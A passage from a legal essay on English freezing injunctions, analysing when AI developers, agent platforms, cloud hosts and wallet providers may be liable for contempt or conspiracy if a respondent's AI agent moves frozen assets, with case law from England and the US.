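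"Assist" naturally means actively helping to make the payment, such as by signing a transfer. "Permit" covers some failures to act. A High Court judgment quotes the Court of Appeal as explaining in *Templeton Insurance v Thomas* (2013) that "permit" refers to a party "standing by while a breach of injunction takes place". A company can hardly stand by in that sense if it has no power to intervene, so what each company can control matters a great deal.

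A journal article on banks, published by i-law, describes the duty more broadly, as doing what one reasonably can to preserve the assets. But paragraph 17 still requires the third party to have acted knowingly, so failing to take a reasonable step is not always contempt.

The company must also know something about the payment. If it sees £50,000 leaving one account, it cannot tell from that alone whether Ms R is breaking the order, because it does not know what else she owns or whether an exception applies.

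According to Solicitors Journal's *Hold it right there*, the Court of Appeal decided in *Law Society v Shanks* and *Bank Mellat v Kazmi* that a third party may give a respondent their own asset unless it has notice that the respondent will probably dispose of it in breach of the order. A cloud company could therefore return Ms R's files when she closes her account, even if they include a private key, but it should not do so if she has just told its support staff that she needs the key that night to get her coins away from the claimant.

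### Whose knowledge counts inside a company

A large company may receive the order in one department and process the payment in another. In *Z Ltd*, Eveleigh considered a bank whose head office knows of an injunction but whose cashier, unaware of it, honours a cheque. He did not think an applicant could establish contempt simply by adding the head office's knowledge to the cashier's act. The person with notice must have authorised the payment, or must have deliberately done nothing despite knowing that colleagues would probably make it under a general authority that person had given them. Carelessness, or even recklessness, would not be enough unless the bank's indifference amounted to defiance of the court.

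This reasoning also works well for automated services, where software does the cashier's job. Nobody at an agent platform individually authorises Ms R's £50,000 payment. But a manager who reads the order on Wednesday, knows that the system will keep making her payments and decides not to intervene is in much the same position as the head office that chooses not to warn its cashiers.

The applicant would fail if a support worker put the email in the wrong queue and no one who understood it saw it before Friday. The concrete case would not help the applicant much, because the companies in it were themselves under injunctions, whereas a third party's liability depends on its knowledge.

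Eveleigh's approach seems to favour badly organised companies, since an efficient legal department learns things that a chaotic one does not. His exception for defiant indifference limits that advantage. A platform that loses one email is only careless, but a judge could well find defiant indifference if it throws away every court order it receives so that it can say it knew nothing.

### A bank that paid out two hours after notice

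*Customs and Excise v Barclays Bank* (2006) decided whether an applicant can claim the lost money from a notified bank that was merely careless. The Commissioners of Customs and Excise were pursuing two companies for unpaid VAT, and on 26 January 2001 they obtained a freezing injunction of up to £1.8 million against one of them, Brightstar. The order, set out in the first judgment in the case on The National Archives' site, gave Brightstar's Barclays account number and warned that anyone notified who knowingly assisted a breach would be in contempt.

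The Commissioners served a copy on the bank at 12.33pm on 29 January. At about 2.30pm the bank let money leave the account, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Duty of care*. Similar payments followed from the other company's account, bringing the total the two companies moved to more than £2 million. The Commissioners sued the bank for negligence. The judges decided the legal point on assumed facts, before any trial of the bank's conduct.

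The trial judge held that the bank owed the Commissioners no duty of care, and the Court of Appeal disagreed. The House of Lords restored the trial judge's decision (HSF Kramer, 2006). The bank had not volunteered to look after the Commissioners' interests, since it had no choice about receiving the order. Lord Hoffmann also reasoned that a court order carries its own remedies, so the Commissioners could not use it to create a separate duty of care. The bank did not have to pay for its carelessness, but it could still have been in contempt if it had acted knowingly.

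An AI company that mislays the applicant's email would have at least as good a defence as Barclays. Like the bank, it did not choose to be subject to the order, and it is usually less closely connected to the money. Even if the applicant proved contempt, it might not recover the money. Litigation Letter, a legal newsletter, summarises an article by Alistair Craig, who concluded that an applicant has no right to damages for a bank's contempt and that the court has no power to award compensation for it. A claim that a company had intentionally joined a conspiracy would be different, but it would require much more than carelessness.

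An earlier case shows that a bank can be in contempt even if it breached a freezing injunction by mistake. In 7KBW's *Z Bank -v- D1 And Others*, a bank had notice of an injunction but kept operating the account because it believed the order applied only if it named the bank or had been formally served on it. Mr Justice Colman found contempt and ordered the seizure of assets, according to the digest of *Z Bank v D1* (1994). He said a "very culpable degree of negligence" had led to numerous breaches and the removal of large sums.

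That description seems to conflict with Eveleigh's view that even recklessness is normally insufficient. The best explanation may be that the bank knew about both the order and the continuing payments and was wrong only about the law. An AI company that reads the order and decides that freezing injunctions concern only banks would be making the same kind of mistake, and would be unwise to rely on it as a defence.

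### Frustrating the order without helping the respondent

Paragraph 17 assumes that the respondent has committed a breach, which may not be true when an AI agent makes the payment. If Ms R had taken every precaution, or the agent's key had been sealed so that she could not access it, a judge might hold that the transfer was not her act. A company that deliberately allowed the transfer could then argue that there was no breach for it to assist.

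The House of Lords' *Attorney General v. Punch Ltd* (2002) suggests that this would not always protect the company. In 1997 a judge had ordered David Shayler, a former officer of the Security Service, not to disclose information from his work until a trial decided what he could reveal. *Punch*, a magazine, knew of the order and hired him as a columnist. In July 2000 its editor, James Steen, sent the government a draft article for comment. The government's lawyers asked for changes, but he published the article without making them. A judge fined the magazine's publisher £20,000 and Mr Steen £5,000.

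The government argued that Mr Steen had defeated the injunction's purpose by his own act, though it could have accused him of helping Mr Shayler to break it. Lord Nicholls accepted this as a separate ground for contempt. A third party who acts independently of the respondent can be in contempt for doing what the order forbids the respondent to do, if the third party means to interfere with justice and the act has a significant effect on the case.

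Mr Steen said he thought the order was meant to protect national security, and that nothing in the article would harm it. This belief did not help him, because Lord Nicholls held that the purpose of such an order is the effect the court intended, as shown by the order's terms. Here, that was to keep the specified information confidential until trial. By publishing, Mr Steen made a decision that he knew the court had reserved for itself.

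The same reasoning would apply to an engineer at an agent platform who knows of the injunction, thinks it unfair and overrides a spending limit so that Ms R's AI agent can send everything abroad. It would not matter whether Ms R had asked for help or whether the engineer believed that she would win at trial. The Supreme Court similarly distinguished intention from motive in a 2021 case about a man who revealed the result of one of its judgments early. According to Crimeline's *Her Majesty’s Attorney General v Timothy Crosland*, a person can intend to interfere with justice even if their motive is to bring about an outcome they consider just.

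An applicant can prove intention without an admission. In *Attorney-General v Newspaper Publishing plc* (1987), Lord Justice Lloyd said that intention can exist without any desire to obstruct the court, and that a judge will infer it more readily the more obvious the interference is. But *Punch* does not make everyone who reduces Ms R's wealth guilty of contempt. Her other creditors may still enforce their own debts, and paragraph 18 lets a bank set her balance against what she owed it under a facility it gave her before it had notice. Lord Nicholls was also dealing with confidential information, which permanently loses its confidentiality when published. A court would have to extend his reasoning to cover money that might still be recoverable.

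### Five companies behind one AI agent

Several companies may contribute to a single payment, with very different amounts of control over it. The table covers cases where the applicant has given each company Ms R's name and any account details the applicant knows.

| Company | Can it identify Ms R's AI agent? | Can it see a payment coming? | Can it stop the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of downloadable model weights | No | No | No |
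| Provider of a model over the internet | Only if she has her own account with it | Sometimes, in the model's output | Often, by refusing further requests |
| Agent platform | Usually | Usually, before the software acts | Yes, by pausing it or cutting off its access to her money |
| Cloud host | It can identify her server, but perhaps not what runs there | Rarely | Yes, by shutting down the server |
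| Wallet provider that controls the key | Usually | Yes, when the AI agent asks it to sign | Yes, by refusing to sign |

None of the companies can be in contempt under paragraph 17 for help it gave before it knew of the injunction. The platform may have designed the feature that sent Tuesday's £200,000 abroad, but it was not knowingly helping anyone break an order at the time. Whether each company is in contempt depends on what it does or doesn't do after Wednesday's email.

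The maker of downloadable weights is the least likely to be in contempt. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model on their own computer. The maker doesn't know who has copies and cannot recall them. Even if it publishes an improved version on Thursday, after reading the order, it offers the same file to everyone and has no reason to connect that file with Ms R's money. It could still be in contempt if it helps her individually. If she asks its engineers how to make her AI agent ignore a bank's fraud warnings, and they tell her, knowing why she wants to, that may be knowing assistance.

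A company that provides a model over the internet is more involved, because it does new work for each request. Ms R's AI agent sends it the account balance and her goal, and the model sends back text that may include a command to pay £50,000. The provider could search that text, but its employees don't ordinarily read it. If her AI agent reaches the model through another company's platform, the provider may see only the platform's account, which thousands of customers use. It could not then stop Ms R's payments without cutting off the platform's other customers, and should tell the applicant so. If she has her own account, the provider can suspend her access, though her software might switch to a different model within seconds.

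The agent platform is much more exposed. It may store Ms R's goal, her spending limits and the connection to her bank, and it can often intervene when a payment is authorised. If it receives a properly addressed copy of the order and does nothing, "permit" is a natural description of its conduct. Short of closing her account, it could require Ms R to approve each payment herself, which would let her pay suppliers but stop the software from spending without her. The platform still could not ignore a payment it knew to be forbidden, but it would no longer be leaving the AI agent free to make one on its own.

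The cloud host rents out the computer on which the software runs. It knows who pays the bill but may be unable to see what the machine is doing, especially if Ms R encrypts her data or uses a protected chip. It may be able to stop the payment only by turning off the server, which would also shut down her website, payroll and customer records. If the AI agent's only key is inside a chip on that server, turning it off could also put the coins beyond everyone's reach, including the applicant's. A host facing these risks has a good reason to ask the applicant's lawyers, or the court, before it acts. It would have no such excuse if it knew that the server did nothing except move Ms R's coins and that suspending the server was safe.

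A wallet provider that controls the key most resembles a bank. When Ms R's AI agent asks it to send £50,000 of coins, the provider can sign the transfer or refuse. If it signs knowing of the breach, it is plainly assisting. A provider that only supplies wallet software, and leaves the key with the user, has no such choice and is closer to the maker of the weights. If a transfer needs two keys and the provider holds one, it can also refuse. An applicant therefore needs to know how the wallet works before accusing its provider.

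### Is it enough to leave an automated service running?

A notified company may say that it did nothing after Wednesday, and that its computers carried on serving Ms R as they served every other customer. It could add that no employee examined the £50,000 payment, so no one knowingly assisted it.

That argument is strong if the applicant's email contained only the order and Ms R's name. The platform might have several customers with that name, and its employees would not know whether her AI agent made payments. Even after identifying her, they might reasonably suppose that she was using the agent to pay rent and suppliers, so they would know at most that a breach was possible.

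Suppose instead that the email gave her account number, attached the record of Tuesday's transfer, and explained that she had only £950,000 left in England and had told the software to keep sending spare cash abroad until the end of the week. Any further investment abroad would now almost certainly break the injunction. If the platform's legal team reads that email on Wednesday and leaves the AI agent running, automation doesn't explain why the company allowed the next payment, because someone chose to leave the service on knowing what it would probably do.

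The platform can still say that it had only the applicant's word for these facts. An applicant's lawyer may exaggerate, and a company with no access to Ms R's other accounts cannot check her total. That is a better reason to ask her for an explanation and pause the riskier payments in the meantime than to do nothing for two days. A judge would probably be more sympathetic if the platform had begun investigating and the payment went out before it could finish. Nobody should expect a software company to find one account among millions within two hours, when a bank that had the account number failed to do so.

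The applicant would have less success against a company that provides a general service. Electricity also keeps the AI agent running, but it would be absurd to hold the power company in contempt for failing to cut off Ms R's street. A company's contribution should count as assistance only if it is closely connected with the forbidden payment and the company can withhold it from Ms R in particular. An agent platform's service meets this test, and a wallet provider's signature certainly does. Whether a cloud host's service meets it depends on what else runs on the server.

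### Giving notice to software

No one is notified merely because an AI system has read the order, since software is not a legal person. This applies if the applicant sends the order to an email address that an AI model monitors, or pastes it into the developer's customer-service chatbot. It also applies if Ms R's own AI agent finds the order in her inbox and summarises it correctly.

It is harder to say whether the company behind the software has notice. If a platform invites customers to send legal documents to an address and lets software open the messages, the applicant can fairly say that the document reached the company. But contempt requires more than delivery. Paragraph 17 applies to a company that *knowingly* helps, and on Eveleigh's approach a human being must have the necessary knowledge. On that approach, an order that only a chatbot has read and filed does not give the company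 that knowledge, much as an unopened letter would not.

A company could abuse that rule by having software answer all its legal mail and ensuring that no employee ever saw it. As in *Quoine*, a judge could consider why the people behind the software set it up that way. If they wanted to avoid learning about injunctions, the company's indifference might well be defiant. If the company just bought a tool that sorted one email badly, this is the carelessness that the courts declined to punish in *Z Ltd* and the Barclays case.

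When Ms R's AI agent reads the injunction, the text may appear in the host's logs, but the host does not know what the injunction says merely because it has stored the text. But if the software raises an alert and an employee reads it, that employee knows of the order, even though no lawyer wrote to the company. Eveleigh's test depends on knowledge of the terms, regardless of who supplied it.

If a company let its software freeze an account whenever an injunction arrived, fraudsters could shut down a competitor by sending a forged one. The applicant can avoid most of these problems by writing to the company's registered office and legal department, giving the account details, and asking a named person to confirm that they have read the order.

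### American law and "active concert"

American federal courts use narrower wording. Under Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys, and other people "in active concert or participation" with them, provided each has actual notice. The rule has no equivalent of the English word "permit", so American courts have had to decide when an internet company's continued service counts as active participation.

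In *Blockowicz v Williams* (2010), a family obtained an injunction requiring two people to remove defamatory posts from several websites. The defendants did not respond. One of the sites, Ripoff Report, had a policy of never removing posts and refused to take these down. The family argued that the site's owner and manager were helping the defendants to disobey. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that inactivity alone did not count as helping. The owner and manager had done nothing to help the defendants since the injunction and had not been in contact with them.

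*Arista Records v Tkach* (2015) reached the opposite result. After record companies forced the music-streaming site Grooveshark to close, unknown people opened a copy under a similar name, and a federal judge in New York made a temporary order against them. Cloudflare, a network company, did not store the music, but its computers translated the site's name into the numerical address that browsers need, and they continued to do so after Cloudflare had notice of the order. Cloudflare argued that its service was automatic and passive, and that the site would remain online without it. The judge held that Cloudflare was in active concert with the operators because its service helped visitors reach the forbidden site, even though another company could have supplied the same service.

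The two cases differ in what the company did after notice. Ripoff Report left an old post up, while Cloudflare helped each new visitor reach the site. An AI agent needs new computing power, and usually new output from a model, each time it makes a payment. Its platform and model provider are therefore closer to Cloudflare, and the maker of weights that Ms R downloaded last year is closer to Ripoff Report. The cloud host differs from Ripoff Report because it runs a program that continues to act, rather than only storing something.

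*Tkach* also addresses the objection that companies cannot police the entire internet. The judge later narrowed the order so that Cloudflare did not have to search for new copies of the site, but had to act once it knew of them, including when the record companies told it. An English judge could do something similar under paragraph 17 by requiring a platform to deal with the account the applicant identified, without making it search for every other AI agent Ms R might be using.

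These decisions are limited guides to freezing injunctions. Both concerned speech or copyright on public websites, where anyone could see the breach continuing. Ms R's payments are private, and many are lawful. An English applicant also has to prove contempt beyond reasonable doubt, which makes it harder to rely on what a company must have realised. But in England the word "permit" would weaken the *Blockowicz* argument about inactivity, provided the company knew of the breach and could have stopped it.

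### How the Law Commission would treat non-parties

Under the Law Commission's 2024 proposals, a company that helps Ms R would probably come within general contempt rather than breach of an order, because the order does not tell the company to do anything. HSF Kramer read the proposals this way and gave non-parties who help to move assets as an example.

General contempt would be harder for the applicant to prove. Under the Law Commission's *Contempt of Court Report (Part 1) on Liability* (2025), general contempt requires conduct that interferes with the administration of justice in a non-trivial way, or creates a substantial risk of doing so, and an intention to interfere. By contrast, Ms R would be liable for breaching the order unless she could prove one of the three defences.

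In its 2024 consultation summary, the Law Commission asked whether a lower threshold, recklessness, should be enough for non-parties in cases of general contempt that did not involve publication. A reckless person knows of a risk and unreasonably takes it. A platform would be reckless if it thought Ms R's AI agent might be about to empty her account but left it running to avoid the trouble of investigating. The Commission rejected recklessness in its final report, so the platform would not be liable unless the court was sure that it intended to interfere.

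The proposal's effect would depend on how judges infer intention. A company that knows a forbidden payment is virtually certain, and continues in order to collect its subscription fee, might still be held to intend the result. Eveleigh's requirement of wilful assistance is already demanding, so the outcome would often be the same as it is now. The clearest difference might come when a bank blocks the payment at the last moment. Under paragraph 17, there would be no completed breach for the platform to have assisted, but under the proposal the platform could be in contempt for deliberately creating a substantial risk of one.

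One argument for putting notified companies in the stricter category is that the penal notice warns "any other person" who knows of the injunction, so a company that has received a copy has been warned. But the warning is against helping someone else to disobey and doesn't order the company itself to do anything, while the Law Commission justified the lower threshold by the clear obligation that an order gives its recipient. The Commission now expects to publish the second part of its report and a draft Bill in spring 2027.

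### The case against wide liability

Banks have departments that deal with court orders, and they have a rough idea of what each payment is. An AI company may know neither the payee nor the purpose, yet it could receive injunctions about thousands of customers. If it were punished for every payment it failed to stop, its easiest response would be to close the account of anyone an applicant named. Ms R might lose her bookkeeping, correspondence and customer support even though the order still allows her to trade. The company might also close the account of a different customer with the same name.

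If the injunction turns out to be wrong, a company that shut down her software cannot restore the contracts she lost as a result. Requiring a model provider to read its customers' requests for signs of a breach would also intrude on their privacy, and the model order imposes no such duty. Paragraph 17 applies to what a company knows, not to everything it might have discovered by monitoring its customers.

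The companies can also argue from Lord Nicholls' reasoning in *Punch* that third parties must be able to see an order's purpose readily by reading it. A company can do that with an order not to publish certain information. But whether a payment is lawful under a freezing injunction depends on the value of all Ms R's assets, which the order does not state. The more a company would have to work out for itself, the less fair it is to punish it for a mistake.

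These objections do not justify giving technology companies complete immunity. Third-party liability gives a freezing injunction much of its force, because a respondent willing to defy the court may still be unable to persuade a bank to do so. If the respondent's AI agent pays with cryptoassets, there may be no bank involved, and an agent platform or wallet provider that knows the facts may be the only company that can stop the payment. The objections are much stronger against punishing a company for what it failed to notice.

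### What the applicant must do for third parties

The courts have long recognised that innocent third parties should not have to pay for someone else's lawsuit. In *Searose v Seatrain UK* (1981), Mr Justice Robert Goff said that freezing injunctions must not bear harshly on them. The same year, in *Clipper Maritime*, a court held that port authorities who had to detain a ship were entitled to an indemnity. The applicant's promises to the court in the model order reflect this policy.

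The applicant must give a copy of the order to anyone it notifies and pay the reasonable costs that the order causes them. The Ministry of Justice's wording includes the cost of finding out whether the notified person holds any of the respondent's assets. A wallet provider that spends two days tracing Ms R's accounts can therefore claim the cost of that work from the applicant. An agent platform that holds no assets should also be able to recover the cost of identifying and pausing her AI agent, because the wording covers reasonable costs generally and gives the search for assets only as an example.

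The applicant also promises to compensate anyone other than the respondent who suffers loss because of the order, if the court decides that it should. This might help a cloud host whose other customers suffer when it has to shut down a shared server. But the applicant may be unable to pay, and the clause requiring a bank to guarantee the promise is optional. When the order ends, the applicant must also take immediate steps to tell the people it notified, so that they can restore the service.

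A company that is unsure what to do can use paragraph 16, which allows anyone notified of the order to ask the court to vary or discharge it so far as it affects them. The company must first inform the applicant's lawyers. A host might propose to leave Ms R's website online and disable only the program that makes payments. Lord Nicholls regarded such an application as the proper remedy for a third party faced with an order that is too wide, but recognised that it can involve delay and expense. A platform may decide that closing the account of one customer who pays £20 a month is cheaper than instructing a barrister.

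Paragraph 19 excuses only banks from asking about withdrawals that appear to comply with the order. An agent platform could ask the judge for a similar clause excusing it from investigating payments below a stated amount to suppliers the respondent has paid before. Her business could then continue, and the platform's engineers would have a rule they could program for which payments to hold back.

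## What if the developer or host is abroad?

Many of the companies that make and run AI agents are American, and some have no staff or property in England. An English judge cannot easily punish such a company, and the standard worldwide freezing order usually isn't intended to do so. But a foreign company that helps Ms R may still have to compensate the applicant, because in 2025 the Court of Appeal held a lawyer in Monaco liable for moving frozen money. Such a claim is easier to prove against someone who carries out a transfer than against a company that leaves its software running.

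The clauses about foreigners appear only in the worldwide form of the order. Suppose now that Ms R has £400,000 in England and £750,000 in an account in New York, and the judge freezes her assets worldwide up to £1,000,000. Her English assets are worth less than that, so she must not use any of them, but she may use a little less than £150,000 of the American money. The platform that runs her AI agent is a company in California. The applicant's lawyers email it the order, and the next day the AI agent sends £200,000 from New York to a company in Panama.

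### The Babanaft proviso

When English judges began to freeze assets worldwide in the late 1980s, they were wary of seeming to give orders to people in other countries. Their solution was a clause named after one of the early cases, *Babanaft v Bassatne*. In the Ministry of Justice model it is paragraph 20, under which the order's terms "do not affect or concern anyone outside the jurisdiction of this court". There are three exceptions:

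- The respondent, and any officer or agent of the respondent appointed by power of attorney.
- Any person who is subject to the court's jurisdiction, has received written notice at their own residence or place of business in England and Wales, and can prevent acts or omissions abroad that breach the order or assist in a breach.
- Any other person, but only to the extent that a court in the country concerned enforces the order or declares it enforceable.

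The order binds Ms R wherever she is, so she gains nothing by running her AI agent from a hotel in Lisbon. If the Californian platform has no connection with England, it falls within none of the exceptions unless an American court acts. It would not be in contempt under paragraph 17 even if its lawyers read the email and knowingly allowed the £200,000 to be moved.

The domestic form has no such clause. An American platform that helps move assets out of England in breach of a domestic order therefore has no express protection, although a judge would probably hesitate to punish it for something it did in America.

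### A US developer with a London office

The second exception is the most likely to affect a large AI company. Suppose a single American company runs the AI agent and also has an office and staff in London. That gives it a place of business in England, which probably makes it subject to the court's jurisdiction. A letter to the London office gives the company the required notice, but an email to its headquarters does not, even if its head of legal reads it. The applicant should therefore write to London even if everyone who can pause the AI agent works in San Francisco. Once notified there, the company is in much the same position as an English platform, and whether it is in contempt depends on what it knows and does.

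In technology groups, the London office often belongs instead to an English subsidiary, which is a separate legal person from its American parent. Because paragraph 20 requires notice at "that person's" place of business, a letter to the subsidiary does not by itself notify the parent. The subsidiary is within the court's jurisdiction, but the exception applies to it only if it can prevent the payment. A subsidiary that sells subscriptions or does research may have no access to customers' accounts, and it cannot give orders to its parent.

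The result could be different if the subsidiary's engineers in London monitor the platform overnight and can pause any account. They could then stop the £200,000 payment, even if the servers are in Oregon and Ms R's contract is with the parent. The subsidiary might object that group rules forbid it to pause an account without approval from California. The applicant would answer that the test in paragraph 20 is whether a person is "able to prevent" the breach, not whether they have permission. A judge who reads the order strictly might hesitate to say that a company is able to do something that would mean defying its owner. The subsidiary's position would be much weaker if it had never asked for approval.

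The applicant could also argue that the London office is a place of business for the parent as well as the subsidiary. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), the Court of Appeal considered whether an English asbestos company was present in the United States through companies there. It asked whether the local company was carrying on the foreign company's business or its own, and gave weight to whether the local company could make contracts binding the foreign one. On that approach, a shared logo would prove little, but it would help the applicant considerably if the London team signed customers up on the parent's behalf.

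### An "agent appointed by power of attorney"

Ms R's AI agent should not fall within the first exception, even though she has given it power to deal with her money. An AI agent is not a person, and English law requires a power of attorney to be made by deed, a formal document that the person giving the power signs in front of a witness. Ms R does not make one by giving software a password. Bringing the agent within the exception would also achieve very little for an applicant, because the court cannot punish software and the order already binds Ms R.

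A foreign company could more plausibly fall within the exception. Some investment firms have customers sign a document that appoints the firm as their attorney, so that it can trade in their name. If Ms R had signed one for the Californian platform, the applicant could argue that the order affects the platform even though it has no office in England. The platform would reply that the exception is meant for someone who manages the respondent's affairs, not a software supplier. That argument is weaker if the platform has used the power to sign transfers for her. Even if the exception applies, the applicant still has to bring the company before an English court.

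### Following foreign law or a foreign contract

Paragraph 21 gives third parties further protection when assets are outside England and Wales. The freezing order does not prevent them from complying with what they reasonably believe to be their obligations under the law of the place where the assets are, or under the law that governs their contract with the respondent. They may also obey an order of the local courts, as long as the applicant's lawyers had reasonable notice of the application for it. If Ms R obtained an American order requiring her bank to pay without giving that notice, she couldn't expect it to protect the bank in England.

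Suppose her New York bank has a London branch, and the applicant serves notice there. If the bank reasonably believes that New York law obliges it to honour her payment instructions, it may do so. An agent platform would find it harder to rely on paragraph 21 if its terms of service let it suspend an account when it receives a court order, because the paragraph covers only obligations and the platform could choose whether to keep the AI agent running. A belief can be reasonable even if it is wrong, so the platform would be wise to take advice from a lawyer who knows the relevant law.

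Cryptoassets may fall outside this protection. If a court treats coins as located where their owner lives, Ms R's coins are in England even though an American wallet provider holds the key, so paragraph 21 does not apply to them. A provider with no English office could still rely on paragraph 20, but one that received notice at its own London office and could refuse to sign the transfer might have neither protection.

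### The lawyer in Monaco

A foreigner whom the proviso protects from punishment for contempt may still have to pay damages, as the Court of Appeal established in *Lakatamia Shipping Co Ltd v Nobu Su/Hsin Chi Su* (2025). The case arose from the same long dispute as the 2014 ruling on whether a freezing order covers a company's assets.

Nobu Su, a Taiwanese businessman, owed Lakatamia more than US$47.6 million under two English judgments and had been subject to a worldwide freezing order since 2011. He was the real owner of Cresta Overseas, which owned two mortgaged villas in Monaco. A court-ordered auction of the villas in 2015 raised €65.1 million. After the lender took its share, about €27 million went to the client account of Cresta's lawyer, Arnaud Zabaldano. On Mr Su's instruction, a director of Cresta, Chang Tai-Chou, told Mr Zabaldano on 21 February 2017 to send almost all of it to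 a company that Mr Su's mother owned. Mr Zabaldano transferred the money two days later, and it was soon gone.

Lakatamia's lawyers had sent Mr Zabaldano a copy of the freezing order in September 2015. He said he had thought it unimportant because they had only copied him into a letter and had not told him what to do. The trial judge found that Mr Zabaldano knew about the order, the unpaid debt and Mr Su's ownership of Cresta, but accepted that he honestly believed he had to follow his client's instructions. The judge dismissed the claim because, in the judge's view, the Babanaft proviso protected a lawyer in Monaco.

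The appeal judges disagreed and held Mr Su, Mr Chang and Mr Zabaldano all liable for unlawful means conspiracy. Lord Justice Males quoted Lord Justice Sales, who had explained in an earlier case that it might be wrong to impose penalties like those of the criminal law on a person abroad, but that someone who deliberately helps to defeat the court's order should not escape a claim for compensation.

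### What the applicant must prove in a conspiracy claim

That earlier case reached the UK Supreme Court as *JSC BTA Bank v Khrapunov* (2018). It arose from the freezing order against Mukhtar Ablyazov, whose loan agreements tested the extended definition of assets. The bank alleged that Ilyas Khrapunov, who lived in Switzerland, had helped Mr Ablyazov break the order by dealing in the assets of Swiss, Belizean and Russian companies and creating a trail of false documents. Mr Khrapunov argued that contempt of court could not count as unlawful means for this tort. The judges unanimously rejected his appeal. They treated unlawful means as conduct without just cause or excuse, which includes breaching a freezing order. Because the appeal was about whether an English court could hear the claim, they decided that the bank's allegations would amount to a tort if true, but did not decide whether they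 were true.

Lord Justice Males adopted a summary of the tort under which a claimant has to prove each of these elements on the balance of probabilities:

1. Two or more people reached a combination, arrangement or understanding, which can be informal.
2. They intended to injure the claimant, though this need not have been their main purpose.
3. They took concerted action, meaning that they actively participated.
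4. At least one of them used unlawful means.
5. The claimant suffered loss as a result.

Mr Su used unlawful means by breaching the freezing order. It therefore did not matter whether Mr Zabaldano had himself acted lawfully under Monaco law.

His honest belief did not help him either. In *Racing Partnership* (2020), a majority of the Court of Appeal had held that a conspirator must know the facts that make the means unlawful but need not know that the means are unlawful. Lord Justice Lewison disagreed. In *Conspiracy theories*, Warwick and Patel (2025) warn that people in competitive business deals may now face conspiracy claims even if they believed they were acting lawfully, and argue that the courts need to explore the limits of the tort further.

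A defendant who deliberately avoids finding out about a freezing order is treated as knowing about it. The trial judge thought Mr Chang might have done what Mr Su told him without understanding why. Lord Justice Males said it "beggars belief" that a director of at least three companies under the same freezing order did not know about it. Even if Mr Chang did not know, he must have deliberately turned a blind eye.

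The rules on intention are more favourable to a defendant. A defendant intends harm if they act deliberately, knowing that the harm will follow, or if they pursue a gain that they know they cannot obtain without causing the claimant's loss. Foreseeing that their conduct will probably harm the claimant is not enough.

For a company, the two kinds of liability compare as follows.

| Issue | Contempt under paragraph 17 | Unlawful means conspiracy |
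|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | Beyond reasonable doubt | Balance of probabilities |
| Effect of the Babanaft proviso | Usually protects a company abroad | No protection |
| Standing by while the AI agent pays | Can be enough, if the company knows of the breach and could stop it | Probably not enough without an understanding with Ms R |
| Result | Fine or seizure of assets | Compensation for the applicant |

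### A company that only supplies the software

Garson (2025), in *Court Of Appeal Clarifies Scope For Claims Against Foreign Third Parties*, concludes that anyone who has notice of an English freezing order and assists in a breach risks paying damages. The warning is sensible for a foreign company, but the applicant has to prove more than notice and assistance to win damages.

A conspiracy needs at least two people. An AI agent is not a person, so Ms R cannot conspire with hers, however elaborate the plan it makes with her. The applicant must find another person or company that shared her aim.

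Mr Zabaldano held the money, received an instruction about that sum and told his bank to send it. Perhaps nobody at the Californian platform discussed the £200,000 with Ms R or knew about it until it had gone. The platform agreed to provide software in return for a subscription, probably long before the freezing order existed, and that was not an agreement to defeat her creditors. If the company does nothing after it receives the order, it is also hard to call that active participation, and the tort has no equivalent of the word "permit" in paragraph 17.

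Intention is another obstacle. The platform earns the same monthly fee whether Ms R's money stays in New York or goes to Panama, so its gain does not depend on the applicant's loss.

The applicant's best reply, also available in a contempt case, is that a platform makes a deliberate decision if it leaves the service on knowing that the next payment will be a breach. An understanding need not be express, and a judge could perhaps infer one from a company's decision to keep serving a customer whose purpose it knew. No reported decision appears to go that far, and it would be a large inference if nobody at the company had communicated with Ms R since learning of the order.

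A small amount of human help could change the answer. Suppose the platform's fraud filter blocks the £200,000 payment. Ms R tells a support engineer that she needs the money in Panama before an English claimant can reach it. The engineer finds the freezing order on her file and switches off the filter. A person at the platform now knows the relevant facts and has acted to help her achieve the result she described. If the engineer's knowledge and acts count as the company's, or the company is vicariously liable for them, its position is much closer to Mr Zabaldano's. Believing that an English order had no force in California would not help the engineer.

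Other facts could have a similar effect, such as the platform charging a percentage of whatever it moves out of a creditor's reach, advertising its AI agents as a way to defeat freezing orders, or renewing an expired permission at Ms R's request after reading the order. A manager who tells staff not to open the applicant's letters, because he suspects what is in them, risks the same finding as Mr Chang.

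The applicant would also have to prove that the payment caused a loss. Lakatamia could do this because the trial judge found that, if the money had stayed in Monaco, Lakatamia could have enforced its judgments against it. An applicant cannot show such a loss until it has won the main claim against Ms R and has a judgment to enforce.

If there is already a judgment, the applicant may have an alternative claim under the Marex tort, for knowingly inducing a breach of the rights under that judgment. Lakatamia brought this claim too. The Court of Appeal called it "a novel and developing tort" and left open whether Mr Zabaldano's belief that he was entitled to make the transfer gave him a defence.

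### Whether the Monaco decision will last, and what it is worth

Mr Su applied for permission to appeal in February 2026, according to the UK Supreme Court's case summary, *Lakatamia Shipping Company Limited and others (Respondents) v Nobu Su*. He challenges both the new findings of fact and the way the judges applied *Khrapunov*. His application is not among the July decisions listed in the UK Supreme Court's *Permission to Appeal* (2026). Unless the Supreme Court changes it, the ruling on the proviso binds the High Court.

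A claimant who wins damages in England may be unable to collect them abroad. In October 2024 Mr Zabaldano obtained a default judgment in Monaco declaring that the English decision to hear the claim against him was not enforceable there, and that he had done nothing wrong by making the transfer. The judgment was under appeal a year later. The English judges said that it could not affect their decision, but it may well affect whether Lakatamia can collect anything from him in Monaco. A damages claim against an American developer is therefore worth more if the developer has assets in England.

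### Asking a foreign court for help

An order from a court where the company or the money is may be a better way to stop the payment. The applicant needs the English court's permission first, because in the undertakings attached to the Ministry of Justice's model order, the applicant promises not to enforce the order abroad, or seek a similar one there, without permission. A separate promise covers information obtained under the order, so if Ms R's affidavit reveals a wallet with a Californian provider, the applicant needs permission to use that information in an American case.

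In *Dadourian v Simms* (2006), the Court of Appeal gave guidelines for deciding whether to allow an applicant to enforce an English freezing order abroad. Enforcement must be just and convenient and not oppressive, and the judge should consider the interests of people who may become involved in the foreign case. The applicant should show a real prospect that there are assets in that country and a real risk that the respondent will dissipate them. The foreign order should not normally put the applicant in a better position than the English one.

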